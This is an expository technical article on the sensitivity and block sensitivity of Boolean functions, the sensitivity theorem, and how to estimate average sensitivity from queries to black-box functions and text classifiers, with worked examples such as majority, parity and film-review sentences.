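# Sensitivity of a function as a measure of robustness, and how it is estimated for black-box models

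## What sensitivity means for a Boolean function

The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of places in that input where a single change alters the output. The idea comes from theoretical computer science, where it applies to Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return one bit. Hatami, Kulkarni and Pankratov (2010), in *Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture*, trace it to Stephen Cook, Cynthia Dwork and Rüdiger Reischuk, who used it to find a lower limit on the number of steps a parallel computer needs to compute a function. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, applied the idea to language, replacing bits with words, and researchers have since estimated sensitivity and closely related measures for language models. Sensitivity is attractive partly because it looks like the opposite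 of robustness, the property of giving the same answer when the input changes a little. How far that holds depends on which changes one counts and how one averages over inputs, and both choices have exact definitions for Boolean functions.

### Counting single changes

A Boolean function on $n$ bits assigns one of two values to each of the $2^n$ inputs $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$. The formulas are shortest when the bits and the output take the values $+1$ and $-1$, so that $f:\{-1,1\}^n\to\{-1,1\}$. By convention, $-1$ stands for true (the bit 1) and $+1$ for false (the bit 0), so the parity of the bits is their product.

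Write $x^{\oplus i}$ for the input $x$ with its $i$th bit changed. This is the simplest kind of perturbation, a changed version of an input that one uses to see whether the output changes too. If it does, the perturbation causes a flip. The sensitivity of $f$ at $x$ is the number of bits whose change causes a flip:

$$s(f,x)=\#\{\,i : f(x^{\oplus i})\neq f(x)\,\}.$$

The maximum sensitivity is the largest value at any input, $s(f)=\max_x s(f,x)$. Complexity theorists usually call this number simply "the sensitivity of $f$".

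One can also go bit by bit. The influence of bit $i$ is the probability that changing it causes a flip, when $x$ is uniformly random (each of the $2^n$ inputs is equally likely):

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]=\Pr_x\big[f(x^{\oplus i})\neq f(x)\big].$$

The influences add up to the average sensitivity, which also goes by the name of total influence:

$$I[f]=\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Inf}_i[f]=\mathbb{E}_x\big[s(f,x)\big].$$

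The two expressions are equal because both count the pairs of an input and a bit whose flip changes the output. The sum groups these pairs by bit and the expectation by input.

Influence began as a measure of voting power. O'Donnell (2021) credits the geneticist Penrose with the idea and says that the lawyer John Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965 and sued the board of Nassau County, New York. The board had six weighted votes, of 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2, and a motion needed at least 58 of the 115 to pass. Any two of the three largest votes total at least 59, while one of them plus all three smaller votes totals at most 56. The majority of the three largest votes therefore always decided the outcome, and the other three votes had zero influence.

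Even functions of three bits can differ widely in sensitivity. Parity, the product $x_1x_2x_3$, depends on whether the number of true bits is even or odd. Changing any bit flips it, so its sensitivity is 3 at all eight inputs. Majority has sensitivity 0 at the two inputs where all three bits agree, because no single change alters the output, and 2 at the other six, where changing either of the two matching bits flips it. Its average sensitivity is $12/8=1.5$ and its maximum is 2. AND is true only when all three bits are true. Its sensitivity is 3 at that input, where changing any bit flips the output, 1 at the three inputs with exactly one false bit, and 0 at the remaining four, for an average of $6/8=0.75$. A function that copies one bit and ignores the rest, which O'Donnell calls a dictator, has sensitivity 1 at every input.

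The differences in average sensitivity widen as the input length $n$ grows. Average sensitivity is $n$ for parity, grows like $0.8\sqrt n$ for majority, and stays at 1 for the function that copies one bit. For AND it is $n\,2^{1-n}$, which soon becomes negligible.

### Changing several bits together

Single changes miss some weaknesses. Take the function of four bits that is true only on 1100 and 0011. At 0000 no single change produces either of those strings, so the sensitivity there is 0. Changing the first two bits together does flip the output, though, and so does changing the last two. Noam Nisan introduced block sensitivity to count such groups. If $x^{\oplus B}$ is $x$ with every bit in the set $B$ changed, then

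$$bs(f,x)=\text{the largest } k \text{ with disjoint sets } B_1,\dots,B_k \text{ such that } f(x^{\oplus B_j})\neq f(x) \text{ for every } j.$$

At 0000 the block sensitivity is 2. A block may consist of a single bit, so block sensitivity is never smaller than sensitivity.

In this example, sensitivity and block sensitivity differ only at particular inputs. Their maxima are both 4, since at 1100 each of the four single-bit changes makes the function false. Separating the maxima requires more bits. A function of sixteen bits, arranged in four rows of four, can do this if it is true when at least one row is 1100 or 0011. At the all-zero input, flipping any one of eight disjoint pairs changes the output, so the block sensitivity there is 8. No input has a sensitivity above 4. When the function is false, each row has at most one bit whose flip changes the output, because 1100 and 0011 differ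 in every place and no row is one step from both. When it is true, any such bits lie in a single row. A construction by Rubinstein follows this pattern at every size, and Hatami and colleagues report that its maximum sensitivity grows like $\sqrt n$ while its maximum block sensitivity grows like $n$.

For monotone functions, maximum sensitivity and maximum block sensitivity are equal. A function is monotone if changing an input bit from false to true never changes the output from true to false. Majority, AND and the function that copies one input bit are all monotone. As *A study of distributional complexity measures for Boolean functions* (2024) recounts, Nisan proved that a monotone function's maximum sensitivity equals its certificate complexity, which is the number of bits that suffice to guarantee the output at the hardest input. Maximum block sensitivity lies between these two measures,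 so it equals them both. Sensitivity and block sensitivity can still differ at a single input. For example, when three voters are unanimous, changing one vote doesn't change the majority but changing two does, so the sensitivity there is 0 and the block sensitivity is 1.

A different approach is to disturb all the bits at once and ask how often the output survives. Draw $x$ uniformly, and make a noisy copy $y$ by keeping each bit with probability $\rho$ and otherwise replacing it with a random bit. The noise stability of $f$ is

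$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho[f]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)f(y)\big]=2\Pr\big[f(x)=f(y)\big]-1.$$

With $\rho=0.8$, each bit changes with probability 0.1. O'Donnell compares this to an election in which some votes are misrecorded, and asks whether the same candidate still wins. If each bit changes independently with probability $\delta$, the probability that the output changes is at most $\delta\, I[f]$, where $I[f]$ is the average sensitivity, and is close to this bound when $\delta$ is small.

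| Three-bit function | Parity | Majority | AND | Copy of one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of each bit | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Average sensitivity | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum block sensitivity | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Noise stability at ρ = 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Chance of the same output at ρ = 0.8 | 76% | 86% | 93% | 90% |

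### Average sensitivity as average degree

There is exactly one way to write a Boolean function as a polynomial in its bits in which no bit appears squared. This is its Fourier expansion. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, use three-bit majority as their example:

$$\mathrm{Maj}(x)=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3.$$

In general, $f(x)=\sum_S \hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i$, where $S$ runs over all sets of positions, $\hat f(S)$ is the coefficient of the term for $S$, and the number of bits $|S|$ is that term's degree. Because the output is always $+1$ or $-1$, the squared coefficients add up to 1, so we can treat each square as its term's share of the function.

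Now change bit $i$. Every term containing $x_i$ changes sign and every other term stays as it was, so half the difference, $\frac12\big(f(x)-f(x^{\oplus i})\big)$, consists of just the terms that contain $x_i$. Its value is $\pm1$ when the change causes a flip and 0 when it does not, which means that the average of its square is the influence of bit $i$. The average of its square is also the sum of its squared coefficients, since the product of two different terms averages to zero over all inputs. So the influence of a bit is the total squared weight of the terms that contain it. Adding up over all bits counts each term once for every bit in it:

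$$I[f]=\sum_S |S|\,\hat f(S)^2.$$

Average sensitivity is thus the average degree of the terms, weighted by their squared coefficients. For majority, the three single-bit terms carry 3/4 of the weight and the three-bit term carries 1/4, which gives $1\cdot\frac34+3\cdot\frac14=1.5$, matching the direct count. (O'Donnell and Tan mistakenly print both weights as 1/2, which would make the average sensitivity 2.) Parity is a single term of degree 3. Noise stability has the same form with $\rho^{|S|}$ in place of $|S|$, so for majority it is $\frac34\rho+\frac14\rho^3$. Noise shrinks the terms that combine many bits the most.

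A low average sensitivity therefore limits the weight on high-degree terms. At most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weight lies above degree $I[f]/\varepsilon$. For example, a function of a thousand bits with average sensitivity 2 has at least 90 per cent of its weight on terms of 20 bits or fewer. Hahn and colleagues build on this when they say that a sum of simple pieces, each combining only a few bits, can approximate a low-sensitivity function but does no better than chance on parity. Ehud Friedgut proved that a function with average sensitivity $k$ agrees, on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, with a function of only $2^{O(k/\varepsilon)}$ bits. This bound does not depend on $n$, but for ordinary values of $k$ and $\varepsilon$ it is so large that it matters only for very long inputs.

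A function can have nearly all its weight on low-degree terms and still have high average sensitivity. Majority on $n$ bits has nearly all its weight on terms below some fixed degree, however large $n$ is, but its average sensitivity grows with $\sqrt n$ because the small remaining weight is on terms of very high degree.

Average sensitivity also has a lower bound. If $f$ is true on a share $p$ of inputs, its average sensitivity is at least $4p(1-p)$, by the Poincaré inequality. For a function that is true on exactly half its inputs, this bound is 1, and only functions that copy or negate a single bit reach it. Three-bit AND can have an average sensitivity of 0.75 because it is false on seven of its eight inputs. A value below 1 therefore partly reflects unbalanced outputs, and comparing the average sensitivities of two functions makes little sense without checking how often each function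 is true.

### The sensitivity theorem

The degree of $f$, written $\deg(f)$, is the number of variables in the largest term of its Fourier expansion. By the early 1990s theorists knew that degree, maximum block sensitivity and several measures of computational complexity are all within a fixed power of one another. One of these measures is decision tree depth, the number of bits one must read in the worst case to determine the output, when the choice of each bit can depend on the values already read. Nobody knew whether maximum sensitivity was also within a fixed power of these measures, and Nisan and Mario Szegedy asked whether some constant $C$ gives $bs(f)\le s(f)^C$ for every Boolean function. The claim that such a constant exists became known as the sensitivity conjecture, and for almost thirty years the best upper bounds on block sensitivity were exponential in sensitivity.

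Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved that

$$s(f)\ge\sqrt{\deg(f)}.$$

Nisan and Szegedy had already bounded block sensitivity by twice the square of the degree, and Avishay Tal had removed the factor of two. Together these give

$$bs(f)\le\deg(f)^2\le s(f)^4,$$

which settles the conjecture with $C=4$.

The proof treats the $2^n$ inputs as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ in one bit. Suppose that $f$ has full degree $n$ (otherwise, fix the bits outside one of its largest terms), and multiply $f$ by the parity of all $n$ bits. The coefficient of the full-degree term is not zero, so the product takes one of its two values on a set $H$ containing more than half of the corners. Two neighbouring corners in $H$ have the same product but opposite parity, so $f$ takes opposite values on them. The sensitivity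 of $f$ at a corner in $H$ is therefore at least the number of neighbours that corner has in $H$. This step goes back to Craig Gotsman and Nati Linial.

The remaining step was to show that any set $H$ of more than half the corners contains a corner with at least $\sqrt n$ neighbours in $H$. Exactly half is not enough, because no two corners with an even number of 1s are neighbours. Huang gave every edge a plus or minus sign so that the cube's matrix of connections, $A_n$, satisfies $A_n^2=nI$, where $I$ here is the identity matrix. Half of its eigenvalues are then $\sqrt n$ and the rest are $-\sqrt n$. The matrix formed by keeping only the rows and columns for corners in $H$ still has an eigenvalue of at least $\sqrt n$, by Cauchy's interlacing theorem. A matrix with entries 0, 1 and $-1$ can have an eigenvalue that large only if some row has at least $\sqrt n$ nonzero entries, and the nonzero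 entries in a corner's row mark its neighbours in $H$.

The bound on degree is the best possible. The four-bit function "($x_1$ or $x_2$) and ($x_3$ or $x_4$)" attains it, with degree 4 and maximum sensitivity 2. The fourth power in the bound on block sensitivity may be higher than necessary, since the most extreme examples known when Huang wrote had block sensitivity of only about $\frac23 s(f)^2$. *On Condensation of Block Sensitivity, Certificate Complexity and the AND (and OR)* (2026) still cites the theorem for a fourth-power bound.

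For robustness, this means that if a function has small maximum sensitivity, no input has many disjoint groups of bits that change the output when flipped together, even if flipping any one of those bits alone does not. Such a function is also simple by the other measures. For example, the inequalities collected in *A study of distributional complexity measures for Boolean functions* bound its decision tree depth by $s(f)^9$, however long the input. Small average sensitivity gives no similar guarantees. AND on $n$ bits has degree $n$ and maximum block sensitivity $n$, but its average sensitivity is close to zero for large $n$.

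### Worst-case and average robustness

Huang describes sensitivity as a discrete counterpart of the smoothness of continuous functions. Where sensitivity is low, a small change in the input seldom changes the output. *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics* (2017) describes a similar requirement for voting systems, the natural desire that very similar sets of votes should typically have the same outcome. Average sensitivity, $I[f]$, quantifies this robustness for one kind of error. If one randomly chosen bit of a random $n$-bit input is flipped, the output changes with probability $I[f]/n$. With 101 bits, that probability is 100 per cent for parity, about 8 per cent for majority and about 1 per cent for a function that copies one input bit.

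However, an average can hide large differences between inputs. AND on 20 bits has an average sensitivity of about 0.00004, but at the one input where it is true, all 20 bits are decisive. For someone who cares mainly about the true cases, it is as fragile as a function can be. Majority on 101 bits has an average sensitivity of about 8, but the sensitivity is 0 on about 84 per cent of inputs and 51 on the rest, where the vote is as close as it can be. For this reason, *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) uses the sensitivity profile, which is the number of inputs that have each possible sensitivity.

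Worst-case robustness concerns an opponent who chooses the change, and perhaps the input as well. Maximum sensitivity, the usual worst-case measure, counts the separate single changes that would alter the output at the worst input, but an opponent needs only one. At any given input, the opponent can succeed with a single change whenever the sensitivity is above zero. A function that copies one bit has sensitivity 1 at every input, so the opponent always succeeds, whereas a single change can alter the majority of 101 bits on only 16 per cent of inputs. Under random errors, the copy is the more robust of the two, so no single number from the table above can rank them without knowing where the changes come from.

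Every non-constant Boolean function has at least one input where flipping a single bit changes the output. Such a function is true at some input and false at another, so if the first input is changed into the second one bit at a time, the output must flip at some step.

### From bits to models

For a function of three bits, one can compute all of these quantities from a table with eight rows. There is no such table for a trained model, and access is often black-box, which means one can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights or its gradients (the derivatives that show how the output responds to each part of the input). An average then has to be estimated from a sample, with the number of queries depending on the desired precision, and the sample may miss the input where the maximum occurs.

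A bit has only one alternative value, but a word has thousands, most of which would make nonsense of the sentence. Measuring sensitivity for text therefore also requires choosing the probability of drawing each changed version of an input. These probabilities are called the perturbation distribution, and the model or rule that produces the changed versions is called the generator. Hahn and colleagues, whose version of sensitivity for text uses groups of words, want the distribution to favour inputs that could plausibly occur, because a function's behaviour on strings nobody would write may have little to do with how hard the task is. The same classifier can have high sensitivity under one distribution and low sensitivity under another, so a sensitivity figure for text means little unless the distribution is also given.

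Task sensitivity is how often the correct answer changes under perturbation, and model sensitivity is how often a model's answer changes. The two are equal for a perfect model, so Hahn and colleagues estimate a task's sensitivity by measuring a model that performs well on it. An imperfect model can be more or less sensitive than the task. If the task is parity, the correct answers to any two neighbouring inputs differ, so a model that gives both the same answer is wrong about exactly one of them. A model that always gives the same answer has sensitivity 0 and is right half the time. If the task is to judge whether a review is favourable, replacing "film" with "movie" is a meaning-preserving perturbation, one that should not change the correct answer. If the model's answer flips, at least one of its two answers is wrong. High model sensitivity directly indicates a lack of robustness only for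 perturbations of this kind. For any other perturbation, one also needs to know whether the correct answer changes.

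## Estimating the sensitivity of an unknown Boolean function from queries

Suppose we can only send inputs to a Boolean function on $n$ bits and read its outputs. A complete table takes $2^n$ queries, which is about a million for 20 bits. For 100 bits it is about $10^{30}$, so we have to estimate the average sensitivity from a sample.

### Counting flips on random pairs

The basic algorithm has four steps:

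1. Draw an input $x$ uniformly at random.
2. Draw a position $i$ uniformly from the $n$ positions.
3. Query $f(x)$ and $f(x^{\oplus i})$, and record a flip if the outputs differ.
4. Repeat this $m$ times and multiply the share of pairs that flipped by $n$.

The flip rate $p=I[f]/n$ is the probability that a random pair flips, so the estimate is correct on average for every function. Ron, Rubinfeld and colleagues call this method direct sampling in *Approximating the influence of a monotone Boolean function in O(√n) query complexity* (2011).

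How many pairs it takes follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value. If $\hat p$ is the share of flips among $m$ pairs, then

$$\Pr\big[|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big]\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable probability of failure $\alpha$ and solving for $m$ gives the rule that Jiang and Hickernell (2014), in *Guaranteed Monte Carlo Methods for Bernoulli Random Variables*, build into their software:

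$$m=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil.$$

An error of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence requires $\ln 40/0.005$ pairs, which rounds up to 738, or 1,476 queries. This number does not depend on the number of bits, so 738 pairs are enough for twenty bits or for a billion.

However, multiplying the flip rate by $n$ also multiplies its error. At $n=100$, an error of 0.05 in the flip rate becomes an error of 5 in the average sensitivity. That is accurate enough to distinguish parity, whose average sensitivity is 100, from majority, whose average sensitivity is about 8. It is not guaranteed to distinguish majority from a function that copies one bit, whose average sensitivity is 1. Estimating the average sensitivity to within 1 requires a flip rate accurate to within $1/n$, so the number of pairs grows with $n^2$, reaching 18,445 at $n=100$. Choosing the queries more cleverly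 cannot avoid this growth in general. Ron and colleagues cite a result by Matulef, Servedio and Wimmer that when the average sensitivity is large, estimating it to within a fixed amount takes on the order of $n^2$ queries.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it has to hold for every flip rate. The standard deviation of $\hat p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$, which is largest at $p=\frac12$ and shrinks as flips become rare. When Jiang and Hickernell ran their rule 500 times on probabilities between 0.001 and 0.1, all 500 answers fell within the tolerance, although the rule guarantees only 95 per cent. Even at $p=\frac12$, the usual normal approximation requires 385 pairs instead of 738, but it has no finite-sample guarantee.

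Another option is to draw fewer inputs and test all $n$ positions of each, which takes $n+1$ queries per input and gives the exact sensitivity there. Whether this helps depends on how much sensitivity varies between inputs. For a function of 101 bits that copies one of them, a single input gives the right answer, 1, while 1,020 random pairs (2,040 queries) leave a standard error of about 0.3. Testing every position works worse for majority on 101 bits, whose sensitivity is 0 on most inputs and 51 on the rest. With 2,040 queries, the standard error is about 4 when every position of 20 inputs is tested and about 0.9 with random pairs. The 738-pair guarantee applies only to pairs drawn independently. Testing 100 positions on each of ten inputs produces 1,000 pairs but only ten independent observations.

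### Why small sensitivities cost more

If a function of 100 bits copies one of them, its output will differ within only about seven of 738 random pairs. The estimate will usually fall within 0.7 of the true average sensitivity of 1. An error of 0.7 is small on a scale from 0 to 100, but too large to distinguish this function from one whose average sensitivity is 0.5. The error in a small value should therefore be judged as a fraction of that value, which is called the relative error.

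When $p$ is small, the relative standard error of $\hat p$ is about $1/\sqrt{pm}$, where $pm$ is the expected number of flips. A relative error of 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence therefore requires roughly 400 flips. At a flip rate of $I[f]/n$, that takes about $400\,n/I[f]$ pairs.

| Number of bits | Pairs for a flip rate within 0.05 | Pairs for an average sensitivity within 1 | Pairs for 10% relative error, if the average sensitivity is 1 |
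|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 738 | 738 | about 7,300 |
| 100 | 738 | 18,445 | about 38,000 |
| 1,000 | 738 | 1,844,440 | about 384,000 |

The last column uses the normal approximation and the others use Hoeffding's inequality. At 1,000 bits, the last column's figure is the smaller of the two large ones, even though it is for an error of 0.1 rather than 1, because its calculation assumes that flips are rare.

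Exact bounds exist as well. Huber (2013), in *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin*, gives a method whose average number of trials is at most

$$\frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{\eta^2p\,(1-\frac43\eta)}$$

for a relative error $\eta$, and proves that no method valid for all $p<\frac12$ can do better than a constant factor below this. For a flip rate of 0.01, a relative error of 10 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound is about 85,000 pairs and the lower bound about 8,400. Both are proportional to $1/p$, so halving the average sensitivity doubles the cost.

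However, choosing $m$ this way requires knowing $p$, the quantity being estimated. Huber (2022) points out in *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* that an average over a fixed number of trials has no guarantee on its relative error. If the flip rate is low enough, the sample will probably contain no flips, and the estimate will be zero, a relative error of 100 per cent.

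The remedy is to sample pairs until a fixed number of flips, $k$, has occurred. The number of pairs needed to get one flip has mean $1/p$ and a standard deviation of nearly the same size, so the average over $k$ flips has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt k$ for every small $p$. *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2025) reviews this approach, which is called inverse binomial sampling. If the $k$th flip comes at pair $m$, the unbiased estimate of the flip rate is $(k-1)/(m-1)$. The procedure never stops on a constant function, so in practice it needs a limit on the number of queries.

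### How few queries could be enough

Direct sampling draws each pair without using earlier answers. For general functions, an adaptive algorithm, which chooses each query based on earlier answers, does not do much better. Ron and colleagues prove that any algorithm that estimates the average sensitivity to within a constant factor needs at least on the order of $n/I[f]$ queries, written $\Omega(n/I[f])$, and direct sampling achieves this.

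Their proof makes an insensitive function sensitive by changing it on a small share of inputs. The input has 1,024 bits, the first ten of which form an address with 1,024 possible values. One function copies the first bit and has average sensitivity 1. A second function does the same except at ten secret addresses, where it returns the parity of the remaining 1,014 bits. Those addresses cover about 1 per cent of inputs, but flipping nearly any bit of those inputs changes the output, which raises the average sensitivity to about 11. The two functions give identical answers until a query lands on a secret address, so earlier answers offer no clue about where to look next. Fifty queries, each at a new address, have only about a 40 per cent chance of finding one.

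Monotone functions, in which changing a bit from false to true never makes the output false, allow a shortcut. Start from a random input and turn randomly chosen true bits to false, one after another. Along this walk the output can change at most once, from true to false. It is therefore enough to query the two ends, and a walk of $w$ steps tests $w$ neighbouring pairs for the price of one. The probability that the ends differ is close to $w\,I[f]/n$ as long as the walk is short compared with $\sqrt n$. Ron and colleagues repeat such walks until a fixed number of them have flipped, then multiply the share of flips by $n/w$. The number of queries is

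$$O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\log n}{I[f]}\right)$$

for a fixed relative error, where $O$ marks an upper bound up to a constant factor.

The majority function on 101 bits shows why longer walks help and why their length must be limited. A single step down flips the output about 8 per cent of the time, and a five-step walk flips it 34 per cent of the time. But the five-step walk gives an estimate of 0.34 × 101/5 = 6.9, while the true average sensitivity is 8.0. The estimate is low because the walk flips the output only if it starts from an input with 51 to 55 ones, and such inputs become rarer as the number of ones moves away from the middle. The method also fails without monotonicity. On parity, a two-step walk flips the output twice, so its endpoints always agree and the estimate is zero.

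The shortcut cannot be improved much, because Ron and colleagues prove in the same paper a lower bound of $\Omega\big(\sqrt n/(I[f]\log n)\big)$ queries for monotone functions with average sensitivity of at least a constant. They again hide a function at a small set of addresses, but this function must now be monotone too, so they use majority instead of parity. Majority's average sensitivity is only of order $\sqrt n$, so the addresses must cover a larger share of the inputs to raise the overall average sensitivity by the same amount, and fewer queries suffice to find them.

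The journal version, *Approximating the influence of monotone Boolean functions in O(√n) query complexity* (Ron, Rubinfeld, Safra, Samorodnitsky and Weinstein, 2012), replaced the random walks with a simpler construction based on chains of inputs and removed the logarithm from the upper bound.

The saving in the 2011 algorithm is only theoretical for inputs of ordinary size, because with the constants in its proof and a relative error of 10 per cent, the prescribed walk does not reach two steps until the input has more than 70 million bits. Longer walks are possible but risk the kind of bias seen with majority. More importantly, nothing guarantees that an unknown function is monotone. Without that guarantee, the general lower bound applies, and the only option is to draw pairs until enough of them flip.

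### When the noise affects every bit

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2019), in *Approximating the noise sensitivity of a monotone Boolean function*, ask the same question about noise sensitivity, the probability that the output changes when each bit flips independently with probability $\delta$. It carries the same information as noise stability:

$$\mathrm{NS}_\delta[f]=\tfrac12\big(1-\mathrm{Stab}_{1-2\delta}[f]\big).$$

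Direct sampling also works here. It repeatedly draws an input and a noisy copy, queries the function on both, and counts how often the outputs differ. Estimating $\mathrm{NS}_\delta[f]$ to within relative error $\eta$ takes on the order of $1/(\mathrm{NS}_\delta[f]\,\eta^2)$ pairs, and over a wide range of parameters no algorithm for general functions can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

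The number of query pairs needed again depends on how often the output changes, but noise on all bits can make changes more common. For a function of 100 bits that copies one of them, flipping one random bit changes the output 1 per cent of the time, while noise with $\delta=0.05$ changes it 5 per cent of the time, so the same relative precision takes about a fifth as many pairs. However, the result then describes robustness to noise on all bits instead of to a single flip.

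For monotone functions and low noise, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan again find a saving. They split the noise into a downward phase, which turns some true bits to false, and an upward phase, which turns some of the originally false bits to true. For the output to end up changed from true to false, the downward phase must flip it and the upward phase must fail to flip it back. The algorithm gets the probability of the first event from the average sensitivity, using the random walks of Ron and colleagues. For the second, it finds places where the output flips by binary search along a walk, simulates noise that passes through them, and counts how often the change survives. When $\delta$ lies between $1/n$ and about $1/(\sqrt n\log n)$, this takes

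$$O\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt n\,(\log n)^{1.5}}{\mathrm{NS}_\delta[f]\,\eta^3}\right)$$

queries. At $\delta=1/n$, where noise flips one bit on average, the saving over direct sampling is a factor of about $\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithms. It shrinks as $\delta$ grows. For 10,000 bits, the range in which the method applies ends when noise flips about eleven bits on average, and beyond that direct sampling is already close to the best possible.

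### Why a sample cannot find the maximum

All of these methods estimate averages. The maximum sensitivity may occur at a single input, which a sample will almost certainly miss. A 20-bit function that is constant except at one of its $2^{20}$ inputs, such as AND, has a maximum sensitivity of 20 but an average sensitivity of only about 0.00004. OR, which is false only when every bit is false, also has this form, and *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (2025) uses it to show how much the average and maximum can differ.

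A random pair reveals the exception with probability $2^{-19}$, or one in 524,288. The 738 pairs that are enough to estimate the flip rate have only about a 0.14 per cent chance of including a flip. A 95 per cent chance would take 1.57 million pairs, or 3.1 million queries, about three times as many as querying every input once. If a flip does turn up, 38 more queries, one for each of the two inputs' other neighbours, are enough to find the sensitivity of 20.

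A cleverer search does not help, because every input other than the exception returns the same value as it would if the function were constant. If the exception is at a random input, $q$ queries find it with probability at most $q/2^n$. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan give a corresponding bound of $\Omega(2^n)$ queries, in general, for recognising the function that is false everywhere. Only prior knowledge about the function can change this. If the function is monotone, one query at the input where all bits are true is enough, because a monotone function that is false there is false everywhere.

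Sampling can still prove that the maximum is large. If an input has 12 positions where changing any one of them flips the output, the maximum sensitivity is at least 12. An upper bound below $n$ must hold for every input, but a sample leaves most inputs unqueried.

A missed input matters most when a person or process searches for it. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes a case in which language models write programs that simulate a game, and a test compares each program with the real game on random play. If a rule comes into play with probability $r$ in each of $N$ random draws, the test misses an error in that rule with probability $(1-r)^N$. But a planner that uses the faulty program to choose its moves does not play at random, and its search can lead straight to situations that the test never covered.

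### Zero flips in a thousand trials

Suppose 1,000 random pairs produce no flip. If the flip rate were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5 per cent at $p\approx0.003$. So, with 95 per cent confidence, the flip rate is at most 0.3 per cent. The average sensitivity is $n$ times the flip rate, so its upper bound is 0.06 for 20 bits, 0.3 for 100 and 3 for 1,000. A function that copies one input bit has an average sensitivity of 1, so for 1,000 bits, a run with no flips does not rule out a function three times as sensitive.

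The bound on the average also limits how common fragile inputs can be. The share of inputs with sensitivity $k$ or more is at most $I[f]/k$, because otherwise those inputs alone would make the average exceed $I[f]$. With 100 bits and an average sensitivity of at most 0.3, no more than 3 per cent of inputs can have sensitivity 10 or higher, but up to 30 per cent might have at least one bit that changes the output when flipped.

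A thousand trials, each flipping one random bit of a random input, can miss a lot of sensitivity. For example, a function of 100 bits that is true only when six particular bits are all true changes its output in 0.19 per cent of trials on average, so there is a 15 per cent chance of seeing no change in 1,000 trials. Yet on 11 per cent of inputs at least one bit would change the output if flipped alone, and on one input in 64 any of the six would.

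Observing zero flips does not show that the function is constant or that its maximum sensitivity is below $n$. It also gives no information about sensitivity on inputs drawn in another way. If most real inputs have those six bits set to true, then most real inputs are sensitive in six places, compared with only one in 64 uniformly drawn inputs.

### What text does not provide

The 738-pair guarantee assumes deterministic output and inputs of a fixed length. A language model that samples its answers may return different labels for the same text, and the estimator would count this random difference as a flip. Texts also vary in length, and multiplying by $n$ gives a long text more weight than a short one with the same flip rate. Inserting or deleting a word changes the number of positions.

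When bits are uniform and independent, every string is equally likely, so flipping one bit of a random string gives an equally valid one. Words depend on their neighbours, so a sensible replacement sometimes requires changing several words together. For example, when a singular subject becomes plural, the verb has to change too.

Flipping a bit in a string either changes the output or does not, so sensitivity for bits can be measured by counting the positions where a flip changes the output. A word has many possible replacements, and only some of them may change the label. Sensitivity for text therefore has to measure how much the output varies over a distribution of replacements.

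## Block sensitivity for language tasks

Hahn and colleagues treat a task as a function $f$ that takes a text and returns a score between −1 and 1. For a film review, the score is the probability that the review is favourable, rescaled so that +1 means certainly favourable and −1 certainly unfavourable. They measure how much the score changes over plausible replacements by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Their definition extends the Boolean one in stages, each handling one difference between words and bits.

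### From counting flips to measuring variance

The size of the vocabulary is the easiest obstacle, because the theory of Boolean functions already had a version for larger alphabets. Keep every position of $x$ fixed except position $i$, draw a new symbol there with every symbol equally likely, and take the variance of the output. The sensitivity at $x$ is the sum of these variances:

$$s(f,x)=\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Var}\big(f(X)\mid X_j=x_j \text{ for all } j\neq i\big).$$

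For bits, this gives the same count as before. A bit has two equally likely values. The variance is 1 if they lead to outputs of +1 and −1, and 0 if they lead to the same output.

For words, a position can also contribute a fraction to the sensitivity. If the output is always +1 or −1 and a share $q$ of the replacements lead to −1, the variance of the output is $4q(1-q)$. This is 1 when the replacements split evenly and 0.36 when either one in ten or nine in ten lead to −1. The formula does not include the original label, so a position where nearly every replacement changes the label scores as low as one where almost none does. The variance measures how uncertain the label becomes when the word is hidden, which differs from how often a replacement changes it.

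The dependence of words on one another is a harder problem, because even a sensible adjective can be out of place. Hardly anyone would write "a boring, witty, seductive movie". Hahn and colleagues therefore draw $X$ from a distribution $\Pi$ of the texts that occur in the task, restricted to texts that match $x$ everywhere outside the chosen positions. For a group of positions $P$, the resulting variance is the subset sensitivity:

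$$s(f,x,P)=\mathrm{Var}_{X\sim\Pi}\big(f(X)\mid X_j=x_j\text{ for all }j\notin P\big).$$

### Two film reviews

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences that people labelled as favourable or unfavourable, provides an example. Hahn and colleagues removed "gorgeous" from "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and had a language model fill the gap. The replacements included "brilliant", "stylish", "charming" and, less obviously, "shocking". The remaining adjectives are all praise, so a favourable word is likely to fill the gap. A classifier scored every listed version at +1, so the estimated subset sensitivity of that position is 0.

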